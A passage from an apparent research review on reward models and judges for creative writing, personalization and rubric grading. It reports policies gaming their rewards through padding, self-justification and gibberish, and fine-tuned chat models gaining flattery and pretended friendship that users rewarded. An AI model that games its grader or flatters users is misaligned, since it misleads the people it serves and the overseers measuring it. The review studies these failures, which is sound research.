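| Business students | Film synopses by average writers | AI |
| General readers | Work by canonical authors such as Shakespeare | AI |
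| Literature students | Stories by writing students | About equal |
| Literary experts | Stories from *The New Yorker* | Human |
| Literary experts | Film synopses by the writer Patricio Pron | Human |

To explain the conflict, Marco and colleagues analyzed five datasets containing 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes in emotion. They then trained a small statistical model for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer, and recorded which features the prediction relied on. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and rich language. The other, mostly experts, cared more about how themes developed, rhetorical variety and the story's emotional course.

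This suggests that a reward model trained on lay readers would teach a policy to write differently from one trained on critics. However, the experts and lay readers mostly judged different stories. The experts compared AI with professional authors, while the business students compared it with average writers, so part of the disagreement may come from the quality of the human writing. Both groups would have to read the same stories to separate that effect from a real difference in taste.

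### Learning from votes on a forum

Forum votes are by far the most plentiful verdicts. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, used a section of Reddit where people post stories in response to a prompt and other users vote for the ones they like. Raw votes are a poor guide to quality, since an early post has longer to collect them and a famous author gets more. Fein and colleagues therefore built their pairs as follows:

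1. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens.
2. They paired stories written for the same prompt and discarded pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%.
3. They kept a pair only if the story with more votes appeared later, so that extra time could not explain its lead.
4. In 65% of the remaining pairs, the winner was the longer story. They removed pairs until winners were as likely to be shorter as longer.

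This left 43,827 pairs for training, all from before 2023, and 2,480 newer pairs for testing. The filtering mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule reached only about 65% accuracy on the test. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs without the length correction, reached 70% but strongly favoured the longer story.

The main reward models give each story a score, and the difference between two scores predicts which story readers prefer:

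chance that readers prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point higher than B, for example, the predicted chance that A wins is 73%. The best of these models picked the winner in 78% of test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model without special training for the task, was right in 73%. It dates from early 2025, so newer models may do better. Another kind of trained reward model, which only names the better story, also reached about 78%, but fell to 72% when it had to explain its reasoning first.

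It is hard to tell how good 78% is, because Fein and colleagues don't report how often people pick the winner on the same pairs. Votes depend on luck and humour as well as on quality. If the best possible judge could reach only 80%, the reward model would have gained 28 of the 30 points available above guessing, leaving almost nothing to learn. If the best possible judge could reach 95%, the reward model would have gained 28 of 45 points. Its five-point lead over Claude would cover most of the gap between Claude and the best possible judge in the first case, but less than a quarter of it in the second.

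Another of their experiments is closer to what happens in training. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used the reward model to select the best and worst story for each prompt. Crowd workers preferred the story rated best only 56.4% of the time. That is a small advantage for the best of 64 stories over the worst, though Fein and colleagues present it as support for the reward model. The reward model was trained on stories written by people, but when used to train a language model it would have to judge stories written by that model.

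Creative writing is hard to judge even with labels from professionals. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model partly on more than 4,000 pairs of stories labelled by screenwriters, and it agreed with experts on 68% of new comparisons. To prepare some of the training data, they kept only pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the screenwriter whichever story came first. About 1,400 pairs passed, compared with the roughly 1,000 that would have passed if Gemini had guessed at random.

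### A less accurate grader that trained a better writer

A reward model's accuracy on finished stories is also a weaker guide than one might expect to what a model trained with it will learn. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same 32-billion-parameter model, mainly on Chinese writing tasks, with two kinds of reward. One came from a conventional reward model that scored each answer separately. The other came from a pairwise grader, which read two answers, wrote principles suited to that comparison, critiqued both, and gave each a score from 0 to 10.

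During training with the pairwise grader, the policy wrote a group of answers to each prompt. The algorithm picked one at random as a temporary reference, and each answer earned +1 if the grader preferred it to the reference and −1 otherwise. In a group of 16, the algorithm skipped the prompt if 13 or more answers got the same result, because comparisons with an unusually good or bad reference would provide little training signal.

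| | Separate scores | Pairwise grader |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's accuracy on creative writing pairs | 64.7% | 57.5% |
| Trained policy's score on the company's own test | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Trained policy's score on WritingBench, a public test | 8.87 | 8.29 |

The policy trained on separate scores learned to write longer answers, on average 45% longer than the other policy's. It also learned to append explanations of how well it had met the request, with about seven times as much of this self-justification as the other policy. Jia and colleagues also saw some of its answers turn into gibberish. This policy still scored higher on WritingBench, so the public test shared a weakness with the reward.

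This result fits the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which a checker's initial error rate did not predict whether training would collapse. But the two runs also used different training algorithms, so the pairwise grader may not be the only reason for the better result.

The company's own test uses another reward model, which Jia and colleagues trained on human preferences and found to match people's judgments well. People directly compared only a second pair of policies, which started from a model already trained to follow instructions. The policy trained with the pairwise grader beat that starting model 47 times, lost 13 and tied 106. Against the policy trained on separate scores, it won 28, lost 18 and tied 120, a lead that could be due to chance.

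By contrast, comparing two solutions made the judge easier to exploit in the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues. This may be because a solution can look better than another without being correct, whereas readers' judgment is the only standard available for stories, so a story that seems better to readers usually is better.

Researchers also disagree about what to compare answers with. Jia and colleagues avoided a fixed reference because the policy would soon surpass it. *Tournament Style RL* instead compares each answer with a small, fixed set of reference answers of varying quality, and the reward is the share of these it beats. The fixed set keeps the scores stable when the judge makes an occasional mistake. In blind comparisons, people also preferred this method's answers to those from existing methods.

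### Changing the criteria during training

Loss of variety makes stories dull, and it also weakens the training signal. Motwani and colleagues show why with a formula for the quality gained when a judge picks the better of two answers from the same policy:

expected gain = average difference in quality × judge's skill

Skill here means how far the judge's chance of picking the better answer exceeds 50%, with more weight on pairs that differ more. If two stories typically differ by 10 points and the judge is right 70% of the time, using its pick gains 10 × 0.2, or 2 points, on average compared with choosing at random. If the policy's stories become more alike and differ by only 1 point, the gain falls to 0.2. If the gap is still 10 points but the policy now produces stories that mislead the judge, so that it is right only 40% of the time, using its pick loses 1 point. Under idealized assumptions,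 the improvement from a small training step is proportional to this expected gain.

Motwani and colleagues tried to protect both factors by changing the criteria during training. Their policy was a small model, Qwen3-4B, and the judge was a copy of it from before training. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight stories, and the judge compared every pair on one criterion at a time. A story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. The first criterion was whether the story followed the prompt. The researchers then added a new one every 100 steps, such as plot, tension or originality, until there were 13. The newest criterion always counted for half the reward, and the earlier ones shared the other half equally.

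They chose 100 steps after training models on single criteria. Scores on the training criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked at around 100 steps and then fell. The order of the criteria seemed to matter little, since three random orders worked at least as well on one of the benchmarks.

The three professionals described earlier compared the trained model's stories with those of the untrained Qwen3-4B, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time and showed no significant preference for longer ones. Their preference for the trained model was weakest on coherence, at 61.5%.

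No people compared the changing criteria with a fixed list. That comparison relied on automatic measures and model judges:

| | Before training | Fixed list, separate scores | Changing criteria, compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the untrained model, judged by GPT-5.2 | – | 57.5% | 73.9% |
| Repetition score (lower is better) | 11.51 | 13.58 | 7.52 |
| Share of original entropy kept | 100% | 73% | 93% |

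Entropy measures how unpredictable the model's word choices are. A drop in entropy is a useful warning of lost variety, but a model can vary its wording and still tell the same story every time. Some stories from training on the fixed list also contained stray symbols and foreign words, which its judge had not penalized.

When Motwani and colleagues kept the pairwise comparisons but used all the criteria from the start, the policy won 69.6% of comparisons on the same benchmark, so most of the gain there came from comparing stories in pairs. The measured benefit of the full method also depended on the judge. On another benchmark, the trained policy won 69.3% of comparisons according to GPT-5.2 but 59.2% according to Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the trained policy's stories slightly lower rubric scores than the untrained model's. The untrained model was a weak opponent, since the trained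 policy still lost 60% of comparisons with an untrained model twice its size.

### Learning a reward from expert writing

These methods all start from a judge's preferences, which may be the wrong ones. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, an October 2026 report from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues removed one section from good research papers and had leading models write a replacement. Model judges preferred the models' versions to the human originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge. When the judges used an ordinary rubric, they scored the model's version higher every time.

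Their solution was to collect text by proven experts and look for criteria that put it above the model's. It works in a loop:

1. A model continues a passage from the point where the expert's text has been cut off.
2. A second model writes instructions for producing rubrics, and a judge uses these rubrics to score both continuations.
3. The second model studies the cases where the expert lost and revises the instructions, looking for differences in quality and not superficial signs of who wrote the text.
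4. The policy trains on the best rubrics. The process can then start again with the improved policy.

For fiction, the experts were writers of public-domain books. The examples used to develop the rubrics came from prizewinners such as Pulitzer and Nobel laureates. The researchers chose lesser-known works, removed passages the model could recite, and trained a 27-billion-parameter policy to continue stories in the author's style. Its score rose from 2.8 to 8.2 on a scale that fixed the human original at 10, while Claude 5 Opus scored 6.8. In 20 blind comparisons judged by the researchers, the trained policy beat the untrained one 19 times. The advantage is large, but the sample is small and the judges had designed the method.

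The score of 8.2 probably overstates the improvement, because the story policy trained on the same rubrics used to score it, although a different model applied them. In the experiment on research papers, one round of training raised the policy to 11.0 on the first set of rubrics, above the human authors' score. On a second set, aimed at its remaining faults, the policy fell from 10.4 before training to 7.0, a decline that the first set did not show. A second round of training restored the lost points.

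Some evidence suggests that the rubrics measure quality and don't just detect human authorship. The human advantage over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for high-quality research papers, 0.95 for medium-quality ones and 0.37 for low-quality ones. We would not expect this pattern if the rubrics only detected human authorship.

The rubrics missed other changes, however. The researchers measured the form of the stories with a simple program, then tried adding a reward for resembling the human authors on these measures:

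| | Human authors | Before training | Rubrics only | Rubrics and program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.92 | 5.10 | 3.55 | 5.72 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Rubric score | 10 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Training on the rubrics alone doubled the average sentence length, which the program could detect because length is easy to count. The rubric score was the same with or without the correction.

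Total length is also easy to count. Without a length limit, the models wrote research paper sections up to three times as long as the originals and scored higher for it, so the researchers set a target within about 15% of the human length. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treated word limits and other fixed requirements similarly. They combined a reward for writing quality with a separate check for these requirements, and adjusted the weights so that every story that broke one had a negative advantage. Experts preferred the results in 72.75% of comparisons. Developers could limit the length of career advice in the same way, but they have no comparable check for whether the advice suits the person.

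### Whether writing is too easy to judge

Creative writing may be one of the fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe as easy for people to judge. If so, these experiments are about a problem that developers can already manage. Jia and colleagues could recognise gibberish by reading it, and a developer can notice that a policy is padding its stories and change the reward. On a hard-to-supervise task, a reviewer would approve the flawed output. Bowkis and colleagues warn that training for human approval leaves mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. A method that relies on someone noticing the failure could therefore work on stories but fail on safety evidence.

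One reply is that most readers may be unreliable judges of writing too. If crowds and experts prefer different writing, researchers could treat the crowd as the flawed supervisor and the experts as the reference, as in sandwiching.

Experts agree often enough for this if several of them judge each pair. If each story pair has a right answer and experts make independent mistakes, two experts who agree 80.5% of the time are each right about 89% of the time, and a majority of three is right about 97% of the time. The professionals who agreed this often were comparing a small model's stories before and after training, which may be easier than comparing two good stories. Where kappa is closer to 0.4, researchers would need a larger panel.

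The evidence that crowds are systematically wrong by the experts' standard is weaker. Marco and colleagues found a consistent difference in what the two groups valued, but the groups mostly judged different stories. Fein and colleagues trained a reward model on Reddit votes and tested it on benchmarks built around expert judgments and edits. It agreed with one benchmark on 47.8% of 1,210 pairs and with another on 47.2% of 144. Neither result is clearly different from guessing, so the crowd's preferences did little to predict the experts' but were not opposed to them. The benchmark texts were also very different from the Reddit stories.

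None of these training studies ran a direct test, which would train a policy on lay readers' preferences and have both lay readers and experts score the same stories throughout training. If the lay readers' scores kept rising while the experts' scores fell, the test would have reproduced in creative writing the failure that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

The reply works better when the supervisor is a model. The judges in *Aligning Autoresearch* disagreed with the experts in a consistent direction, favoring the models' writing, and this kind of systematic error makes a task hard to supervise. Expert writing is therefore a reasonable stand-in for studying how to detect and correct a model judge's bias when a better standard exists.

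For safety evidence, that better standard may not exist. Nineteenth-century physicists could all be wrong about the aether because the behavior of light doesn't depend on what physicists believe. It is much less clear what it would mean for crowds and critics to all be wrong about a novel they love.

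## Personalization judged by the users themselves

A reader can hardly be wrong about having enjoyed a novel, and personalization relies on the same kind of authority. If someone prefers blunt advice about leaving their job to a gentle list of considerations, no panel of experts can overrule them. The user's own choice between replies therefore serves as the reference verdict for personalization, but it differs from one user to the next.

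### Wanting something and endorsing it

Learning what one user likes resembles learning values. People want different things and rarely state them explicitly, so the model has to infer them from limited evidence such as past choices. People can also mean different things by the same word. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho, 2026) analysed what people from many countries wrote about how AI should behave. Participants seemed to agree that truthfulness matters but meant conflicting things by it, and they openly disagreed about how human-like a model should be and how strict its safety restrictions should be.

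Users' judgments are also somewhat noisy. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of replies, and ten of them repeated the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. When they had found one reply only slightly better, their choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on pairs with a strong preference.

A more serious difference from values is that a person can want something without endorsing it on reflection. After a bad meeting, someone may prefer the reply that tells them to resign tomorrow, but six months later wish the model had argued with them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines "reflective endorsement" as how much a person still supports what happened, judged by their preferences at a chosen later time. The result therefore depends on when researchers ask. A later judgment is not necessarily better,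 because the advice may have changed what the person wants. For example, someone might be content after a model has talked them out of all their ambitions.

People in an unfamiliar situation may not have a settled preference. According to *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), people often form their preferences by reflecting on the choice in front of them. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends asking users for a judgment at the time and again once they have seen the consequences. This is much harder than asking once, within minutes of the reply.

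### The same people two years later

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested whether personalized models please the people they are meant for. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries had rated replies from 21 language models for a dataset called PRISM. They had also described themselves and how they wanted AI to behave, and these are the descriptions that Sepúlveda Coelho analysed. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to compare four models:

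- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with no training on the PRISM ratings.
- The pooled model was the same model after fine-tuning on everyone's ratings together.
- The individual model learned from the same ratings, but with information about who had given each one.
- The prompted model was Llama in its 8B or 70B size, with a description of the user in its instructions. The description contained either demographic facts alone or also a summary of the user's wishes and past conversations.

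Both fine-tuned models learned by direct preference optimization, which makes the reply a person preferred more likely relative to the one they rejected. In the individual model, each user also has ten learned vectors, which the model reads before the prompt as if they were words. The vectors are a mixture of components that all users share, in proportions specific to the user, so what the model learns from one person can help with similar people. Training minimized a weighted sum:

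loss = α × (loss with the user's own vectors) + (1 − α) × (loss with generic vectors)

The second part teaches the model what users like in general, and the generic vectors serve anyone the model has not met.

Each participant had four rounds of conversation: one on any topic, one on something related to their values, one on a controversial subject, and one on their emotional well-being, a type of conversation the 2023 data did not include. In each round, they typed an opening message, saw a reply from each of four models under a neutral label, and picked their favourite. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes before ranking them, rating them from 0 to 100, and stating the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

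| Model | Favourite opening reply | Rating compared with base | Weekly price compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Fine-tuning helped in all four kinds of conversation, including the new one. But the pooled model achieved about three-quarters of the individual model's gain in ratings. The remaining 1.5-point difference was statistically significant, but the final rankings did not clearly separate the two models.

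The pooled model still suited individual users, even though it was trained on many conflicting wishes. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share many preferences, and that the model may also personalize indirectly, because people who ask about the same subject tend to want similar answers and the returning participants may have raised the same subjects as before. The data were also thin, averaging about 46 ratings per person. The small difference therefore shows only that this method learned little more from this much data, not that individuals want nearly the same thing.

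The prompted model's poor result is weak evidence against putting information about users in a prompt. Its replies were the shortest, and most of its disadvantage disappeared after adjustment for length. Kirk and colleagues also used small models and did not optimize the instructions, so a leading system with a memory of its users may do much better.

Even the participants' own judgments were not entirely consistent. The model they rated highest was also the one they would pay the most for 72% of the time. Their stated preferences matched their behavior, such as which model they wrote to first, only 30% to 39% of the time. Their general wishes were steadier. When they reread what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

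### What the users rewarded

Users partly rewarded length. The fine-tuned models' opening replies were on average 71 characters longer than the other models', and each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose the reply. The pooled model lost more of its lead over the base model after adjustment for length than the individual model did. The individual model's lead remained significant, so training on individual ratings had apparently done more than lengthen its replies.

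Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score the conversations for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10. They estimated how each trait related to users' ratings, holding length and the other traits constant. Relationship-seeking here means acting like a friend, for example by claiming to have shared the user's experiences.

| Trait | Change with fine-tuning | Rating points per extra point of the trait | Product |
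|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 | +2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 | +1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 | +0.7 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because a trait can occur alongside high ratings without causing them. It suggests that users mostly rewarded concrete, relevant detail, but that flattery and pretended friendship also raised ratings.

Wen and colleagues had the correct answers, so they could show that their model had learned to mislead people. In PRISM-X, users' preferences supplied both the training signal and the final score, so a model that learned to flatter would appear to have improved. Kirk and colleagues detected the problem only because they measured flattery separately. They did not follow participants to find out whether the flattery did any harm, which is a question for studies of personalized advice and well-being.

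Knowing about the user can make a model more or less accepting of the user's views, depending on the model's role. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models invented descriptions of a user's age, education, personality and other traits. A model judge compared each reply with one written without the description. On requests for personal advice, the personalized replies offered more emotional validation, but the judge found them more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27% of comparisons. In debates, the judge found the personalized reply more open to the user's position 70% of the time. Kelley and Riedl suggest that a model acting as an adviser uses personal details to justify a diagnosis, while a model talking with an equal uses them to justify agreement.

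They also created 250 scenarios in which a long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference, such as wanting to avoid injury but liking extreme workouts. One model played an adviser defending the goal, and a copy played a user who argued for the preference over ten rounds. The adviser increasingly gave way, especially when the user appealed to personal experience. Merely giving the adviser a description of the user made no significant difference.

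These scenarios come closer to testing what a user would endorse, because each one states the user's genuine goal. Real users' genuine goals aren't given in advance, and some users might decide on reflection that they cared more about the workouts.

### Simulated twins

Recruiting 530 people is slow and expensive, so many researchers use simulated users, which are language models told to act and judge as a particular person would. The website experiment by Zhou and colleagues depended on one. To test how well this works, Kirk and colleagues built a simulated twin of each participant by giving GPT-4o the participant's demographic details, statement of values and wishes for AI. In one version of the experiment, the twin read the participant's conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it ranked the models after holding its own conversations with them.

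Across the whole population, estimates of the models' popularity based on the twins' rankings correlated strongly with estimates based on people's rankings, at 0.99 in the first version and 0.98 in the second. But there were only four models to rank, and the twins in the first version ranked the pooled model above the individual one, reversing the comparison that matters most for personalization.

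To measure agreement with individuals, Kirk and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair at a time:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / total number of pairs

Suppose a user ranks four models A, B, C, D, from best to worst, and her twin ranks them B, A, D, C. The rankings agree on four of the six pairs, because both put A and B above C and D. They disagree about the order of A and B, and of C and D. Tau is therefore (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random rankings average 0.

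| Compared with the participant's ranking | Average tau | Pairs in the same order, ignoring ties | Favourite model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin that read the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| Twin that held its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| Participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |

The third row measures people's own consistency. It compares two answers the same person gave in the same round, so repeating the experiment some days later might produce a lower figure. Even so, the twins scored far below it.

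A simulation can match a population's preferences while getting individuals wrong, because errors about different people cancel out. Suppose 60% of users prefer blunt advice and 40% prefer gentle advice. A simulator that randomly assigns these preferences in the same proportions reproduces the split exactly, but it assigns the correct preference to only 52% of users on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). This simulator is good enough for choosing one model for everybody but almost useless for personalization.

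Some of the twins' errors had little to do with the participants. When twins held their own conversations, they ranked the first-listed model best in 44.9% of rounds and the last-listed model best in 7.2%, although the order was random. People did so in 24.1% and 28.6% of rounds. The twins also wrote polished messages that repeated phrases from their profiles, and chose topics such as remote work, while real participants brought up abortion, immigration and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

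The twins were also much more sycophantic than people, averaging 3.4 out of 10 compared with 1.2. In real conversations, flattery by either side predicted more flattery from the other in the next turn. But when a twin became more flattering, the model became less so. A developer who tested for sycophancy only on these twins would miss the escalation that happens with real users.

### Newer simulated users

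GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues describe their simulation method as relatively naive, but the difficulty remains with newer models. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real conversations in which an assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a user's belief, and asked current models to write the user's next message. A model judge then labelled whether each message pushed back, either by disputing the assistant's statement or by insisting on the user's own position.

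| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 points |

The Claude results come from only about 200 conversations, compared with roughly 1,800 for the others. Unlike the others, Luna disputed endorsements as often as challenges, and it reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim, Luna pushed back 16% of the time if another model had judged the claim correct and 58% of the time if it had judged the claim incorrect. For real users, the figures were 7% and 12%. Luna was often correcting the opinion of the user it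 was playing.

The size of Luna's shortfall depends partly on what counts as pushback. Luna often answered a challenge by restating its request ("I meant ..."), and some of these restatements amounted to insisting. If 30% to 50% of all the restatements count as pushback, the gap between Luna and real users shrinks from 12 points to between 5 and 8.

This matters for tests of sycophancy, which often use a simulated user to pressure the model. A simulated user like Luna applies pressure mostly when the model is wrong. A model could pass such a test by getting its facts right and still abandon good career advice as soon as a real user disliked it. Opus and Sonnet reacted to disagreement about as strongly as people do, but they pushed back far too often overall. Huang therefore recommends checking each simulator separately.

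### Faults that only the user noticed

Simulated users and model judges can also rate a system highly while missing what its real users dislike. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, built MyScholarQA, which writes research reports for a particular scientist. It infers a profile of the scientist, including what they know and how they write, from papers they have picked. When the scientist asks a question, it proposes actions suited to the profile, such as adding a section on metrics, and writes a report following the ones the scientist approves.

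Balepur and colleagues first tested MyScholarQA in the usual way, with a model judge and simulated users made from the published papers of computer scientists. Its reports scored higher on all five measures than those of the system it was built on. Given a user's profile, the judge preferred the personalized actions to generic ones in 91% to 95% of comparisons. But five students in an early trial liked the personalized and generic actions about equally often, though all five preferred the personalized reports.

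The researchers then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each as they used the system on their own questions. The scientists were satisfied with 73% of what they judged. Most of their complaints fell under nine faults, none of which the earlier measures had detected:

| Part of the system | Fault | Share of disliked items |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
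| Profile | Treats something true of some papers as true of the user in general | 17.9% |
| Profile | Presents a convention of the field as a personal trait | 12.8% |
| Profile | Draws a false contrast ("You are X, not Y") | 12.2% |
| Actions | Too narrow | 43.8% |
| Actions | Too far from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Too vague to be informative | 38.0% |
| Report | Wrong style or format for this user | 25.3% |
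| Report | Ignores part of an approved action | 22.8% |

Balepur and colleagues then tested whether model judges could find these faults when told what to look for. Four judges received the same material as the user, plus a definition of the fault and six examples, and predicted whether the user had liked each item. For every item a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, so always answering "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the judges did significantly better.

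Some complaints would be hard for any outsider to predict. Users objected to statements in their profiles that were accurate but unimportant to them, and rejected sensible actions because they did not trust the system to carry them out. The study covers only one system and 21 people in one field, and a judge trained on many more such verdicts might do better. But personalization research usually relies on the kind of test that failed here. Balepur and colleagues surveyed 31 personalization papers from a leading language-processing conference in 2025 and found that only two included a study with real users.

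### When the judge already has the criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this result. A model judge and human annotators preferred the same reply in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs of personalized replies.

The pairs came from real users' questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a short rubric of what that user wanted covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply to satisfy the rubric and another to avoid it. The annotators and the judge then scored both replies against the rubric. Neither had to work out what the user wanted, and the users took no part. If a rubric for the job question includes discussing the user's pension, a stranger can check that as well as the user can.

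Annotators also scored the two kinds of reply far apart on the rubric, giving the first about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. A gap that large might by itself make agreement easy, but Ma and colleagues also tested judges on the same pairs without the rubric, so the gap was the same in both tests. The figures below are for Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate judge overall. Random guessing would score 50%.

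| Information given to the judge | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and replies | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Also the user's history and rubric | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

Even the first row may overstate how well the judge accounted for individual users' preferences, because some rubrics describe things that nearly everyone wants, and annotators also rated the rubric-avoiding replies somewhat lower for general helpfulness. Adding users' raw history to the prompt made other reward models less accurate. Their accuracy recovered, and often improved, when a separate model first used the history to guess the rubric.

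Other studies fit the same explanation. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a model judge and human annotators who followed identical guidelines reached a weighted kappa of 0.87. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026) found close agreement on answers to open-ended questions when the judge had the user's profile. In *Puda* (2026), a judge's scores correlated with the average of eight people's scores at only 0.45 to 0.53. The researchers attributed this to the judge applying the criteria strictly while people relied on unstated context.

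He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, studied the harder task of predicting a person's verdicts from their earlier ones. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of replies for helpfulness or harmlessness, and could choose either reply or neither. Language models then predicted an annotator's choices on new pairs after seeing one to eight of that annotator's earlier choices. In some versions, the models also saw the annotator's spoken explanations or a record of their clicks.

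| Basis for the prediction | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| No information about the annotator | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Earlier choices, average of all versions | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Eight earlier choices with spoken explanations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.1% | 55.8% |

On average, the predictions were no more accurate than always guessing the annotator's most frequent answer. On pairs where an annotator had disagreed with the majority, the models predicted that annotator's exact answer about 36% of the time, barely above chance. Spoken explanations helped most, and records of clicks usually made the predictions worse. Similarly, Ye and Benton found that their model expert's critiques were more useful than its scores. An explanation gives the judge some of the criteria that it would otherwise have to infer from the choice alone. He et al. did not ask annotators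 to repeat their judgments, so the highest attainable accuracy is unknown.

Even with a definition of each fault, the judges in MyScholarQA had to infer what the user already knew and wanted to find out, because whether something is "too narrow", for example, depends on both.

A judge that doesn't know the user's criteria may reward responses that only appear personalized. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about the user. Its average personalization score rose from 0.81 to 1.78.

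Spohn and colleagues address this by giving simulated users artificial preferences that the model has to discover. The users write in different styles, and each style is linked to a preference at random. In one run, enthusiastic users may like persuasive replies, and in the next they may dislike them. The reward is the judge's score for persuasiveness, counted as positive if the user likes persuasive replies and negative if not. If the judge gives every reply an 8, a model that ignores the user earns +8 in half the runs and −8 in the other half, which averages zero. Only a model that learns what the users in its run prefer can score above zero on average. For every user with whom the best method tested did worse than an unpersonalized model, there were 1.79 with whom it did better. The drawback is that the preferences are arbitrary, so the test doesn't reward understanding real people.

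The obvious way to get criteria from real people is to ask them. Participants in PRISM-X rated the acceptability of methods that rely on their explicit judgments at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer their wishes from things like chat history or psychological traits. But what people write down may not be enough. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), users described the designs they liked before comparing any, but a model judge given these descriptions predicted their choices less well than a system trained on comparisons. The researchers suggest that some preferences are tacit, or that choosing between two designs forces people to make trade-offs that a description can leave out. Someone writing a rubric for advice about leaving their job might list the salary and the commute, and realise only on reading a reply that they would miss their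 colleagues.

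## Advice graded by written criteria and expert panels

If users cannot list beforehand everything they want from a reply, an expert may be able to do it for them. For example, a careers counsellor who has watched many people leave jobs knows what they tend to overlook. She can list what a good reply to a particular question should contain, and a model judge can check any number of replies against her list. The marks add up to a score, which can also serve as a training reward.

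### From a question to a score

In the scheme that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) use in *Rubrics as Rewards*, each criterion has a label that sets its weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important and 0.3 for optional. A fourth label, "pitfall", has a weight of 0.9 and marks a mistake that the reply should avoid. The judge gives each criterion a 1 if the reply meets it and a 0 if not. Then:

score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of weights

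Suppose a user writes that their manager humiliated them in a meeting, and asks whether to resign tomorrow. The counsellor writes four criteria:

| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Asks how long the user could live on their savings | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends finding another job first | Important | 0.7 |
| Tells the user to check their notice period | Important | 0.7 |
| Acknowledges that the meeting was upsetting | Optional | 0.3 |

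One reply sympathizes, asks about savings, says it is usually better to find another job first, and mentions the notice period. It then says the user can claim unemployment benefit from the day they resign, so leaving tomorrow carries little risk. This reply meets all four criteria and scores 2.7/2.7, or 1. But in many places people who resign without good cause can't claim benefit straight away, and the reply's last sentence contradicts the sound advice before it.

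If the counsellor had foreseen this, she could have added a pitfall, "Avoids encouraging the user to resign at once". The dangerous reply's score would then fall to 2.7/3.6, or 0.75. A short reply that only asks about savings and recommends finding another job first would score 2.6/3.6, or 0.72. The dangerous reply would still score higher because it covers more of the list.

### HealthBench

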